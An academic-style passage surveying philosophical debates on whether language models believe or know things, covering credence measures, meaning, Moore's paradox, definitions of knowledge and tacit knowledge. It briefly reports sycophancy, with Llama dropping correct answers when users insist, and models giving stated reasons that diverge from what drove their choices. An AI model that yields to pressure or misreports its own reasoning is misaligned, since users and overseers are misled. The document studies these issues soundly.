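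The second premise is open to an objection from biology. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, discuss the theory that a state represents whatever it evolved to track. Toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and natural selection favoured these states because they helped toads catch flies. Selection rewarded eating rather than accuracy, but on this theory the states can still be accurate or inaccurate. Training that rewards prediction might likewise produce a standard of accuracy indirectly. Hofweber and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, saying that even a true model of the world would be accurate only as a means to predicting text. But accuracy is also only a means in toads, and perhaps in human eyesight, so Hofweber and colleagues need to explain why people's beliefs pass the test.

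Even if the argument is sound, it covers only models that have had no training beyond predicting text. Hofweber and colleagues describe three ways in which a model might come to meet the standard:

- Human raters reward it for truthful answers, as developers do when they turn a text predictor into a chatbot.
- A camera or other sensor connects it to its surroundings, so that its states respond to what is there.
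- Its developer chooses the training text because it is true.

They conclude that such models "might well have beliefs", though they admit that a rater can reward only what the rater thinks is true and that a camera shows only how things look. Most chatbots have had the first kind of training.

In the third case, the training text has to be true by design, not just by chance. Oddly, this means that two developers could produce models with identical weights from identical text, but if only one of them had checked every page, only that developer's model could have beliefs. An engineer could not discover the difference by examining the weights. Defenders of the possible-worlds account cannot object to this, though, because what a state rules out also depends on how it came about.

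### Representing the world and acting on it

Goldstein and Levinstein draw on existing theories of the mind to divide the question into whether models represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They reach a different conclusion on each.

They take five conditions for representation from leading theories and argue that language models meet all of them. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello without being given the rules or a picture of the board.

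| Condition | Evidence that models meet it |
|---|---|
| Internal states carry information about the world | Probes could tell whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7% |
| Those states help to cause the output | Editing the states for a square changed the moves that Othello-GPT predicted |
| The system reasons with them roughly as people do | Othello-GPT could predict permissible moves even on boards that no legal game can reach |
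| Their structure mirrors what they represent | After seeing how numbers encode shades of red, GPT-3 could work out the numbers for blue |
| A process of selection produced them | Training keeps the weights that reduce errors in prediction |

The third row has the weakest support. Later work suggests that Othello-GPT chose moves partly by using many special-case rules, and Goldstein and Levinstein count the reversal curse as a further negative result. They also say that a system can meet the conditions to different degrees, and that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them slightly.

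They reply to the objection that a model can't represent things it has never perceived. A text-only model has never perceived a cat, but cats caused people to write about cats, and that text shaped the model. A similar causal chain leads from Adams through bibliographers and web pages to the model's weights. They answer the objection that models merely memorise with an experiment on Othello, in which every game begins with one of four moves. Researchers left all the games with one of these openings out of the training data, and the model did just as well on them as on the rest.

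A subject can represent something without believing it. According to interpretationism, a subject has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behaviour. On Stalnaker's version of this view, to believe that p is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if p and one's other beliefs were true. For example, if someone asks an agent to get permission to reprint the novel and it writes to Adams's representatives, it acts as it would if it believed that Adams was the author.

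Pure language models only produce text, which may seem too limited to count as action. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a person whose whole life took place in text could still have beliefs, and that some models now control robots. They also describe coding agents that break a large task into steps, run tests, and change their plans when something fails. But the agents' goals come from users' instructions, and their behaviour may reflect several layers of training and prompting that don't form a single set of desires.

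They think the most serious difficulty is that a small change of wording can make a model behave quite differently. They suggest two possible replies. Each conversation may involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, or there may be one agent with a steady goal, such as pleasing the user, that sometimes says what it doesn't believe.

These replies imply different things about Llama, which usually gave up a correct answer when a user insisted on a false one. The first implies that the agent in that conversation has changed its mind. If knowledge requires belief, it no longer knows the answer, although its weights still contain the information. The second implies that the agent still believes the right answer and is only being agreeable, so it may still know it. The containment definition counts the model as knowing the answer in both cases.

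Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the evidence about action is suggestive but inconclusive. They are more hopeful about settling the question on a representationalist theory, on which a belief is an internal state with the right content and the right role in producing behaviour. Researchers can inspect a model's internal states far more completely than a person's, and Herrmann and Levinstein's four requirements are one proposal about what to look for.

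### Whether a model can be 75% confident

Beliefs also come in degrees, which philosophers call credences, and Lewis's Rule of Belief depends on them. Researchers often report a model's confidence as a percentage. Keeling and Street (2024) ask whether such reports are literally true in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*.

They first argue that researchers mean their reports of a model's confidence literally. A report that a model is 75% confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club* can't be shorthand for a claim about the next token, because the confidence is about a film, not a piece of text. The report also isn't only a claim about a useful number extracted from the model, because many of these researchers want honest models and distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that imitates a well-calibrated person.

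A report that a model has some degree of confidence can be meant literally and still be false. Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have credences, or degrees of belief, but they think the evidence is inconclusive. The best argument that models have them is that credences would explain abilities such as finding a way through a simulated space, but learned patterns in text might explain these abilities too. Probes show that hidden states contain information about which statements are true, but a probe would also succeed if a model had desires that happened to correlate with the truth. Even if a model has a belief-like state, that state might not come in degrees.

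Keeling and Street also doubt all three common ways of measuring a model's credence. The first is to ask the model how confident it is, but chance affects which figure it gives. The second is to measure the spread of its repeated answers, which depends on the temperature and the sampling method. They suggest avoiding that distortion by using the training temperature, usually 1, and sampling from all tokens, but they know of no mechanism that would make the spread match a credence. The third is to use the probability that the model answers "yes".

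Hofweber and colleagues defend a version of the third method. Let a be the total probability of all the ways of saying yes to "Is it the case that p?", and d the total for all the ways of saying no. The model's credence in p is then

cr(p) = a / (a + d).

Suppose a tester asks whether Adams wrote the novel, and the model assigns a probability of 0.30 to "yes" and its equivalents, 0.10 to "no" and its equivalents, 0.50 to "probably", and 0.10 to irrelevant replies. The formula gives a credence of 0.30/0.40, or 0.75, but leaves out "probably", the model's most likely reply.

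Keeling and Street reject the same formula for this reason. "Probably" expresses an attitude to the claim just as "yes" does, but there is no obvious way to combine the strength of the word with the probability that the model uses it. They also object that rewording the question changes the probabilities. Hofweber and colleagues would deliberately leave out "probably" because they regard it as a comment on the speaker's state of mind, and a good measure should let us ask whether such comments match the credence. This is a reasonable way to build a measure, but it doesn't show that the quantity measured is a degree of belief. Hofweber and colleagues also say that their measure covers only the beliefs a model reveals in its answers, so it would fail for a model that lies.

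Hofweber and colleagues argue that if a model has credences and its training aims at truth, its credences ought to obey the rules of probability. A standard argument for this uses the Brier score, which adds up the squared distances between credences and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.8 that Adams wrote the novel and 0.6 that he didn't. Its score is 0.40 if Adams wrote it and 0.80 if he didn't. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 1 as the rules require, would score 0.32 and 0.72. Lower scores are better, so the second pair is closer to the truth whether or not Adams wrote the novel. Hofweber and colleagues see no such obligation for a model trained only to predict text that contradicts itself.

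### Whether a reply expresses a proposition

A more radical objection concerns the words themselves. If a model's reply means nothing, it expresses no proposition, and so nothing that anyone could know. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue as follows:

1. Words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions.
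2. Language models can't have such intentions.
3. Therefore, the outputs of language models are meaningless.

Their case for the first premise begins with ambiguity. Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Most people would judge that what she said was false, even though her words have a true reading that everyone else present would find more natural. What she meant seems to determine which reading counts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye generalise from this case. They argue that any sound or mark could have meant something else, so a speaker's attitudes have to connect it with one set of conventions. These attitudes needn't be conscious. It is enough that Sita's thought about the animal explains why she says "bat".

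For the second premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model learns only which tokens tend to follow which, and that it encodes "bat" the same way whichever meaning is in play. The encoding is the same only at the first step. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, later layers take the preceding words into account, so "bat" can have different hidden states after a sentence about caves and after one about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still reply that any list of numbers has many possible interpretations. But so does any pattern of activity in a brain, and they don't conclude that Sita lacks intentions.

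Externalists about meaning deny the first premise because they hold that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's mind, such as the word's history. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen imagine Lucy, who first learns of the mathematician Peano when she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, although she has read nothing else about him. She can refer to him because she picked up the name from people who used it for him. A model picks up names from text written by such people, so its words can refer too. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever propose that a name in a model's output refers to the main source of the information the model received with that name.

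Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a name requires intending to use it as others do. In Saul Kripke's example, someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor when they use it for the aardvark. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also object to Cappelen and Dever's account on the grounds that millions of people are called Muhammad. On that account, if a famous boxer is the main source of the information a model has learned to associate with the name, the model would be referring to the boxer even when it tells another Muhammad his credit score.

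They also imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but different meanings. A model trained on that community's text could end up with the same weights and outputs as one trained on English, so they conclude that a model's outputs don't respond to meaning. An externalist can accept the example but reject the conclusion, because if history fixes meaning, the two models mean different things by the same words, just as two people might use the name "Peano" for different men.

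The externalist reply seems strong for names but weaker for ambiguous sentences, because history gives these sentences several meanings without determining which one applies. The earlier conversation often determines it. If a user has asked about the 2020 book *Rage*, there is little doubt which book the model's answer is about.

Models might know things even if their outputs were meaningless. Goldstein and Levinstein treat the two questions separately. Someone who reads French sentences aloud without understanding them has beliefs, whether or not the sounds mean anything. The containment definition also applies to states, not words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves treat propositions as sets of possible worlds, and a state can rule out worlds even if the word it produces means nothing. The argument that outputs are meaningless is a stronger objection to explicit knowledge, which requires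 a procedure that answers questions, because a meaningless "Yes" is an answer only because a person reads it as one.

### Judging replies without ascribing beliefs

Someone deciding whether to rely on a chatbot may not need to settle whether knowing requires belief or whether models have beliefs. On a deflationary view, they can treat a model's reply as if it were an ordinary assertion in English and check whether it is true, whether good sources support it, and whether the same method could easily have produced a false reply. Saying that the model knows who wrote a novel then means only that its replies to that question meet these standards, and doesn't imply that it has a mind.

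The deflationist view can accommodate the meaninglessness argument because it requires only that people can gain knowledge by reading models' outputs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare a model's output to an ant's trail that happens to spell out a sentence. A reader can't help giving the trail a meaning, which they call ersatz meaning, and they accept that people can gain knowledge by reading models' outputs in this way. Similarly, the percentages that researchers extract from models can help users, whether or not they reflect credences, if claims marked as 80% likely turn out to be true 80% of the time.

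The deflationary view has drawbacks. To lie is to assert something contrary to what one believes, so without beliefs there is no difference between a model that lies about who wrote the novel and one that is merely wrong. Developers who want honest models need that distinction. The view also doesn't account for facts that a model has encoded but never states. And it implies that a reliable library catalogue knows who wrote every book it lists, unless knowing also requires the ability to answer new questions.

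On an intermediate view, we ascribe beliefs to a model only to predict what it will do. This view restores some difference between lying and error, provided the model behaves regularly enough for the predictions to work.

### Asserting something while denying belief in it

People who assert something normally present themselves as believing it. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd, although both halves could be true. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao et al., 2026) tested whether language models recognise this absurdity.

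Researchers gave 12 models, including Google's Gemma 4 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, sentences built from 200 statements such as "The side gate is closed". In each case, a character called Robin sincerely said the statement followed by "but I don't believe that" (Moore's sentence), "but that's okay" (a harmless sentence) or "but it isn't" (a contradiction). The models had to decide whether what Robin said made sense. Overall, they accepted the harmless sentence most often, the contradiction least often and Moore's sentence in between, as people do. Changing the wording didn't generally make them more willing to accept Moore's sentence.

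In another version, a teacher asks Robin to read a line from a worksheet and add a comment. "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" now makes sense, because Robin isn't asserting the first half. Acceptance of Moore's sentence rose by an average of 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and 40 when they didn't. Acceptance of the harmless sentence rose by only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

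Zheng and colleagues checked whether these judgements came from reasoning about what Robin believes. They described 12 situations to each model and asked how likely Robin was to say various sentences in them. Separately, they gave the model a sentence and asked which situations Robin might be in. The two sets of answers often disagreed. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but can't believe it. Most models predicted that Robin would say it wasn't safe, but when given Moore's sentence, many of them answered that the speaker might be in that situation. Reasoning made such mismatches more common. Without reasoning, they affected 2–34% of the situations the models had excluded, depending on the model family, and with reasoning they affected 27–58%. In the written reasoning, models usually rejected Moore's sentence by citing a rule about assertion or naming the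 paradox itself. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences.

The models in the experiment judged Robin's sentence and made no assertions of their own, so the results are about how models understand assertion, not whether they have beliefs. Tests of whether models can describe other people's beliefs, including false ones, also don't measure whether models have beliefs themselves.

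A chatbot can come close to Moore's sentence by saying that Anne Brontë wrote *The Tenant of Wildfell Hall* and then, when a user asks, denying that it has any beliefs. It would be absurd for a person to say both. But a chatbot's denial is weak evidence about whether it has beliefs, since its developer may simply have trained it to say that.

### Changing evidence and stated reasons

The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a subject believes something only if it can give up that belief when it meets strong contrary evidence. A model's weights don't change during a conversation, which might suggest that it can't have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the model's hidden states do change as new text arrives. They cite a 2021 study in which GPT-2, now a very old model, improved as it saw more examples, much as an ideal reasoner would.

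Hofweber and colleagues doubt that it yet makes sense to speak of evidence for a language model, because it doesn't observe the world. But a library record that a user pastes into the conversation looks like evidence in the ordinary sense. Their doubt is more convincing for changes to the weights, because when a developer edits a model to correct a mistake, the model isn't responding to a reason. In related experiments, they trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text so they could control how often it contradicted itself. The model's probabilities largely tracked the amount of contradiction, but when they updated the model with new facts, the result fell far short of what the rules of probability require.

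Llama showed a different weakness in the experiment by Dutta and colleagues, where it gave up correct answers without being shown a document or an argument against them. Helton's condition requires only that a subject can change its mind, and Llama's answers certainly change, though not necessarily for good reasons.

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested whether the reasons that models give match their choices. They gave four small models, each with and without thinking, choices between two options. Each option had four attributes, and neither option was better on all of them. For example, one drug might have high efficacy but low safety, while the other had medium levels of both. The models had to choose an option and name the attribute that mattered most.

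Freedman and Toni estimated how much weight each model gave to each attribute, using 400 problems in each of three subject areas. They then used the weights to predict each model's choices on 100 new problems, which they repeated and presented in several orders. The predictions matched 80.4% of the choices, so the choices followed a stable pattern. But the attribute a model named matched the one indicated by its estimated weights only 61% of the time. Naming one of the four attributes at random would have matched 25% of the time. The models' rate ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano without thinking, on choices about software, to 85% for GPT-5-mini with thinking, on choices about public policy. When one attribute was plainly irrelevant, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, the models almost never named it.

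Freedman and Toni call this pattern "superficial belief", following a view that belief consists in stable outward behaviour. The stable choices support the claim that models have the kind of dispositions interpretationists look for, although a preference for safety over efficacy isn't a belief about a fact. The mismatch is harder to interpret because the estimated weights are a simplified reconstruction, so some of the disagreement may come from errors in the estimate and not from the model's report.

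Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about a model's explanations of its own answers. If a chatbot names Adams and adds that it is relying on the publisher's records, that explanation may be only loosely connected to what produced the name.

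## How the verdict changes under other definitions of knowledge

Two people can agree that a model believes Adams wrote the novel and still disagree about whether it knows this, if they define knowledge differently. In *Defining Knowledge*, Constanza Fierro and colleagues turned five philosophical definitions into tests for language models. They compared some of the tests on one fact, that platypuses are mammals.

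### Five definitions and the platypus

Under the five definitions, a model knows that p in the following circumstances:

- **True belief.** p is true and the model believes it in a demanding sense. It must be confident of p and of everything that follows from p, and it must not be confident of anything that implies that p is false.
- **Justified true belief.** p is true, the model is confident of it, and there is a justification. Either the training text states p unambiguously, or sound reasoning leads to p from propositions that are already established.
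- **Knowledge as its own category.** Knowledge is not a kind of belief, and p is in a separate store of known propositions, a "knowledge box".
- **Intellectual virtue.** The model arrived at p by a good intellectual practice, such as relying on trustworthy sources, and not by guessing.
- **Prediction.** Having p helps the model make correct predictions in the situations that matter.

Fierro and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open model from 2024, a few questions and took its most probable reply to each. The replies were that platypuses are mammals, that they have fur, that mammals do not lay eggs, and that platypuses do. The last two imply that platypuses are not mammals, which contradicts the first, so Fierro and colleagues concluded that Llama does not meet the true-belief definition.

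They also concluded that Llama meets two of the other definitions. It gave a correct argument when asked to explain step by step why platypuses are mammals, and they counted this as a justification. It passed the prediction test because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true of nearly every mammal.

Oddly, a model could have a justified true belief that p without having a true belief that p. This happened because the test for justified true belief required only high confidence in p, not consistency with all of the model's other outputs.

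The failure also depends on reading "mammals do not lay eggs" as a claim about every mammal. People say that birds fly even though they know penguins don't. Linguists call such sentences generics, and a few exceptions don't make them false. Read as a generic, Llama's answer is compatible with some mammals laying eggs. Its explanation suggests this reading is right, since it described the platypus as a mammal that lacks some of the usual features. A tester could check by asking whether any mammals lay eggs.

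Even if Llama really contradicted itself, it would be harsh to deny that it knows what a platypus is. Infinitely many propositions follow from any p, so a tester can check only a sample, as Fierro and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of being right about each consequence, independently of the others. It has a 37% chance of being right about all of them if the tester checks 100, and less than a 1% chance if the tester checks 500. Whether the model counts as knowing that p then depends mainly on how many questions the tester asks. The prediction definition avoids this problem by considering only relevant consequences and tolerating some mistakes.

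The possible-worlds account needs no such list of questions, but it has trouble with the fact that platypuses are mammals. Many philosophers, following Saul Kripke, think that an animal that wasn't a mammal couldn't be a platypus. If so, platypuses are mammals in every possible world, and on this account Llama knows this trivially, as does a bedside lamp. Yet zoologists once argued about how to classify the animal, so there was something for them to find out. To represent what they didn't know, we need Chalmers's scenarios, in some of which platypuses turn out not to be mammals. The fact that a particular person wrote a novel is a better test case, because someone else could have written it.

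### What counts as a justification

Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, also start from justified true belief but reach the opposite verdict, because they hold that language models lack belief, justification and the ability to evaluate truth. To settle whether a model knows something, people therefore have to agree on both a definition of knowledge and what would satisfy it.

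Llama's explanation is weak evidence of justification if a justification has to be the subject's own reason for believing p. The model wrote the explanation in reply to a second prompt, and the explanation may have had little to do with the first answer. Freedman and Toni found a mismatch of this kind when they compared the reasons models gave with the pattern of the models' choices. Fierro and colleagues require someone to check the reasoning steps, but a model may not have relied on the argument it gives, even if that argument is correct.

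Under the other kind of justification, a statement in the training text, lucky answers can count as knowledge. The model trained on the careless website has this justification for its answer about the one novel that Adams really wrote, because its training text unambiguously attributes that novel to Adams. Gettier raised the same problem for justified true belief in people.

*Defining Knowledge* misleadingly links the justified-true-belief definition to Nozick. His account replaces the justification condition with a sensitivity condition, which the model trained on the website does not meet.

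The virtue definition handles this case better, since copying from a careless website isn't a good intellectual practice. To test whether a model meets this definition, Fierro and colleagues suggest tracing an answer to the training text it came from and showing that the model knows that text to be reliable. A probe might reveal whether the model's hidden states distinguish reliable from unreliable text. *Defining Knowledge* also describes work by Eden Biran and colleagues, who excluded facts that a model could get right without an essential part of the question. If a model answers "Adams" even when the tester removes the novel's title, it is probably guessing from the remaining words.

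The first of these tests risks a regress. If a model must know that its source is reliable, and knowing that also takes virtue, it needs a second reliable source to confirm the first, and so on. A probe avoids the regress because it only tests whether the model's hidden states distinguish good sources from bad, which doesn't require the model to know that they do. Even this requirement may be too strict. A model trained only on the publisher's accurate ledger might be unable to tell good sources from bad, because its training data included no bad ones, but its weights would still rule out every author except the right one. Under the possible-worlds account, that model would have knowledge, just as most people would say that a child who learns the author's name from a well-informed parent knows it.

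### Knowledge as a basic state of mind

The "knowledge box" is meant to represent the view of Timothy Williamson, who treats knowledge as more basic than belief. Philosophers who responded to Gettier mostly looked for a further condition that would turn true belief into knowledge. Williamson thinks no such condition exists. Everything red is coloured, but nobody can define "red" as "coloured and such-and-such" without mentioning red again. In the same way, everyone who knows that p believes that p, but knowledge can't be defined as belief plus something else.

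For Williamson, knowing is a factive mental state, one that a subject can be in only if the proposition is true. Seeing that it is raining and remembering that it rained are particular ways of knowing. Nobody can tell whether someone knows that it is raining by examining only their brain. A store of sentences, by contrast, can contain false sentences, and an engineer can read it without checking anything outside the machine.

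A search of a model's weights therefore couldn't find a part that is its knowledge in Williamson's sense. Two models might have identical weights, one in a world where Adams wrote the novel and the other in a world where Clark did, and at most one of them could know that Adams wrote it. Fierro and colleagues remark that no one has yet identified knowledge components in a language model. This counts against the box, but a follower of Williamson would expect it. Fierro and colleagues also advise avoiding the definition because it makes knowledge indistinguishable from belief. The follower would reject this advice, because the fault is in the test they considered, which was whether a model can state that p.

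Williamson argues that knowledge explains behaviour that true belief doesn't. In his example, a burglar spends all night ransacking a house because he knows there is a diamond in it. If he had only a true belief, based on a false tip that the diamond was under the bed, he might have given up after looking there. Two AI agents searching an archive for Adams's manuscript could differ in the same way. An agent whose true belief that the manuscript is there rests on one forged letter may abandon the search when someone exposes the forgery, while an agent with good independent evidence has reason to carry on.

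Persistence is only a rough sign of knowledge. An agent may also persist out of stubbornness, and Llama 3.2 abandoned many correct answers even though the user offered no evidence against them. A more informative test would discredit one source at a time and check whether the model changes its answer only when it has lost its real grounds for it.

Williamson also holds that a subject's evidence is exactly what the subject knows. E then contains the worlds compatible with everything the subject knows, which is the circular description that no tester can use. Williamson accepts the circularity because he isn't trying to define knowledge in other terms. But because he holds that knowing is a mental state, his view can't be used to decide whether models know facts until someone has settled whether they have minds.

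### A survey of philosophers and computer scientists

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and 36% computer scientists, on whether language models know things now and whether they could in theory. The table gives the results as percentages and leaves out respondents who were undecided or found the question unclear.

| Question | Philosophers: yes | Philosophers: no | Computer scientists: yes | Computer scientists: no |
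|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do language models know things now? | 11 | 54 | 34 | 31 |
| Could they in theory? | 24 | 33 | 55 | 21 |

There were only about 38 computer scientists, so the difference between 34% and 31% is one person. The differences between the professions and between the two questions are much larger. The difference between the questions suggests that some of those who said no were objecting to the models of 2024, not to the idea that a machine could know things.

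They wouldn't necessarily answer differently now that models are far more capable. Better scores on factual questions won't persuade someone who thinks knowledge requires a mind. *The Philosophy of Language Models* traces disputes over models' abilities to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, which new models alone won't settle.

The respondents also rated the five definitions. The virtue definition was the most popular with philosophers, 62% of whom agreed with it, while 47% agreed with justified true belief. Among computer scientists, 57% agreed with each of these two definitions. Both groups thus favoured definitions that are hard to test. The prediction definition is closer to how researchers evaluate models, yet 60% of philosophers rejected it. Fierro and colleagues suspect that the word "useful" in their description of it put some people off.

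The definition based on Williamson was the least popular, and 84% of philosophers rejected it. But it described a store, not a factive mental state, so the result is weak evidence of how many of them reject Williamson's view.

### Instrumental and worldly knowledge

Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, instead propose that language models have their own kind of knowledge, which they call "instrumental knowledge". A system has this knowledge of true propositions because of what it can do, which for a language model means responding well to a wide range of requests.

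They suggest that the ability comes from recognising what task a text poses. On the internet, "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read) usually comes before a summary, and neighbouring sentences in two languages are often translations of each other. A model predicts the next word in such text better if it recognises the task. It might become a good translator this way while learning very little about what the sentences describe.

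Yildirim and Paul contrast this with the "worldly knowledge" that people ordinarily have, which requires a world model, a representation with the same structure as the thing it represents, including how one event causes another. For example, a person who knows that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball uses a mental model of how objects move and fall. On this definition, a subject has worldly knowledge of a proposition only if it uses its world model to grasp what the proposition is about.

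When they asked GPT-4 about the ball and the box, it answered correctly ten times out of ten. When they changed the words to "sphere" and "cube", it answered wrongly eight times out of ten. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but the example illustrates their point. A system that worked out the answer from how round and flat objects behave should give the same answer whichever words the question used, while one that compared how often various phrases occur together might well go wrong with the rarer words.

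If "ball" and "sphere" refer to the same shape here, and "box" and "cube" do too, then both questions are about one proposition. On the possible-worlds account, GPT-4 can't have known it in one wording and not in the other, so the second answer has to count as a failure of access, as with the reversed questions about Tom Cruise's mother. Yildirim and Paul can give a more informative explanation, that the first answer was never based on how objects balance.

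They admit that it takes "a leap of faith" to suppose that predicting text could produce a world model, but they hope compression makes it possible. A model's weights are too few to store all its training text, so training favours compact summaries, and the most compact summary of many descriptions of falling objects might be a description of how objects fall. However, most ways of compressing a text don't recover what produced it.

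Othello-GPT's record of the board is their best evidence that it can happen. They also cite a model that learned to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. Researchers could tell from its hidden states which parts of each protein touch when the protein folds. Both models learned from a narrow field with a fixed set of building blocks, and Othello-GPT needed more than a million examples for a board of 64 squares. The evidence from ordinary language is weaker. In one study, the similarities between colours in language models' internal states correlated at only about 0.2 with the similarities people perceive, although colour is simple and people write about it constantly.

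Yildirim and Paul therefore expect models to acquire worldly knowledge by degrees, and only as far as it helps with tasks common in training. A rough model of liquids is enough to predict whether a spill will run left or right, but predicting its exact path takes a more detailed model and more computation.

More recent evidence fits this cautious view. Barenholtz recovered much of the geography from word associations alone, and Tang and colleagues' models kept no running record of the boxes. Neither result rules out world models, and Othello-GPT seems to have had one. Training on text may therefore be able to produce a world model, but the evidence doesn't support crediting a chatbot with a general one.

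It is less obvious what worldly knowledge of a novel's author would be. Presumably the model would have to represent writing as a human action that has effects. It could then work out that if Clark had written the book, the manuscript would probably be in Clark's handwriting and Clark would have received the royalties. A model that could only produce the name "Adams" on request would have instrumental knowledge at most.

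### Tools, agents and reliability

In *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson (2024) reject both halves of this proposal. They argue that language models are like maps and abacuses, which people use to know things. A map doesn't itself know the way home, and an abacus isn't good at arithmetic. In the same way, a model's answers are true and relevant only by its users' standards, and the tasks it performs are its users' tasks.

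Goddu and colleagues' second objection is that prediction can't produce an understanding of causes. Someone who sees lights on a wall repeatedly turn green, yellow and red can predict the next colour without knowing that the light comes from a traffic signal outside, or what would change the sequence. Psychologists normally use "instrumental knowledge" for what an animal learns about the results of its own actions, and Goddu and colleagues think that people get their concept of a cause from such experience.

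Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, complain that critics call models simplistic without specifying which critical capacities the models lack. This is not quite fair to Goddu and colleagues, who name one: understanding what it is to make something happen. But they don't describe any test that would show a model had acquired it.

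Besides sequences of events, text also contains people's reports of what happened when they unplugged a lamp or mixed two chemicals. A person who had spent years in bed could learn a great deal about causes from such reports. Goddu and colleagues could answer that this person already understood causes from moving their own hands. That answer is less convincing for a model working as an agent, because a coding agent that changes a line, runs the tests and sees which ones now fail observes the results of its own action.

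They would probably say that the agent is still performing someone else's task, with no needs of its own. But an employee who looks up a novel's author for an employer comes to know who wrote it, even if the employee doesn't care. Knowing may require a life in which things matter to the knower, but the argument is incomplete without a further reason why knowing a fact like this requires a need of one's own. No reader today played any part in Anne Brontë's writing her novels, and we all learned that she wrote them from other people's words.

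Defenders of the possible-worlds definition can agree with Goddu and colleagues about what a map is and still say that the map knows the way home, because they count any state that carries the information as knowledge. The two sides then disagree about what "know" means.

In the published version of their article, Yildirim and Paul (2024) redefine instrumental knowledge as knowledge gained by using next-word generation as an instrument. This raises the question of whether the instrument is reliable. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is right whenever the temperature is 20 degrees, but nobody learns the temperature from it, because its reading never changes. The model trained on the careless website has much the same problem, however well it predicts text.

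The account therefore still needs something like the earlier conditions on method, because without them instrumental knowledge is just the ability to give answers that are often true. Someone has to specify which questions the instrument is for and check its answers to them against an independent source.

### Tacit knowledge

A fluent English speaker follows rules of grammar that they couldn't state. Philosophers and linguists sometimes call this tacit knowledge. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) argues that language models can have tacit knowledge of facts, in a sense that the philosopher Martin Davies defined in 1990.

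Davies was looking for something between storing a rule as a sentence to consult and merely behaving in a way that conforms to the rule. Conforming is too weak a requirement, as Budding illustrates with a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its answers might fit a rule about pointed and floppy ears and a rule about slitted and round pupils equally well, so the answers alone needn't reveal which rule describes how the network works.

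Budding explains Davies's three conditions with a network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin".

The first condition, semantic description, is that the inputs and outputs stand for something. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, travel to" are both about where the same building is. Budding thinks language models clearly meet this condition, because their inputs and outputs are words with conventional meanings. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would dispute this for the outputs.

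Causal systematicity, the central condition, requires a single mechanism to produce the answers to all inputs about one fact. Two networks could give the same answers about the Eiffel Tower, one using a shared mechanism for every question and the other memorising each answer separately. An engineer can tell them apart because altering the shared mechanism changes every answer about the tower, while altering one memorised entry changes only one.

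The last condition, syntactic structure, requires inputs about the same fact to share a physical feature that sends them to the same mechanism. Davies thought that neural networks fail this condition. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" may differ from its pattern in "a cup of coffee", so the two may have no feature in common. Budding replies that it is enough for a model to give inputs with similar meanings similar, rather than identical, lists of numbers, so that it processes them in similar ways.

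Her main evidence for systematicity comes from a 2022 study by Kevin Meng and colleagues. They disturbed a model's internal states until it no longer completed a sentence correctly, then restored the states one at a time to see which ones brought the right answer back. This pointed to certain middle layers. They then changed a small part of the weights there, so that a model that had placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris placed it elsewhere. The model also gave the new location when the question was paraphrased, and its answers about most unrelated facts stayed the same. After an edit that placed the tower in Berlin, the model said that a visitor walking to it would pass the Brandenburg Gate.

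Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over to paraphrases, and others affected unrelated facts. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues also found that edits elsewhere in the network could work about as well, so the method for locating a fact may not find the mechanism that matters. The model Budding discusses, GPT-J, is old and small, and newer ones may store facts differently. But the evidence has some support from another small model, in which Jang and colleagues successfully moved a hidden state from one request to another, which suggests a similar shared mechanism.

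The weakened third condition adds less than it seems to. Similar lists of numbers don't guarantee the same fact, because "Anne Brontë" and "Emily Brontë" occur in very similar sentences and a model has to treat them differently. Budding supports the condition partly by pointing out that edits carry over to paraphrases, but that is also the evidence for the second condition, systematicity. In practice, the verdict therefore depends almost entirely on the second condition.

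Reversed questions are a harder case for Budding. If Coda-Forno and colleagues are right that models store the two directions of a fact separately, a model can have one mechanism for questions about what Adams wrote and another for questions about who wrote *North*. It would then have a separate piece of tacit knowledge for each direction, although both directions express the same proposition on the possible-worlds account.

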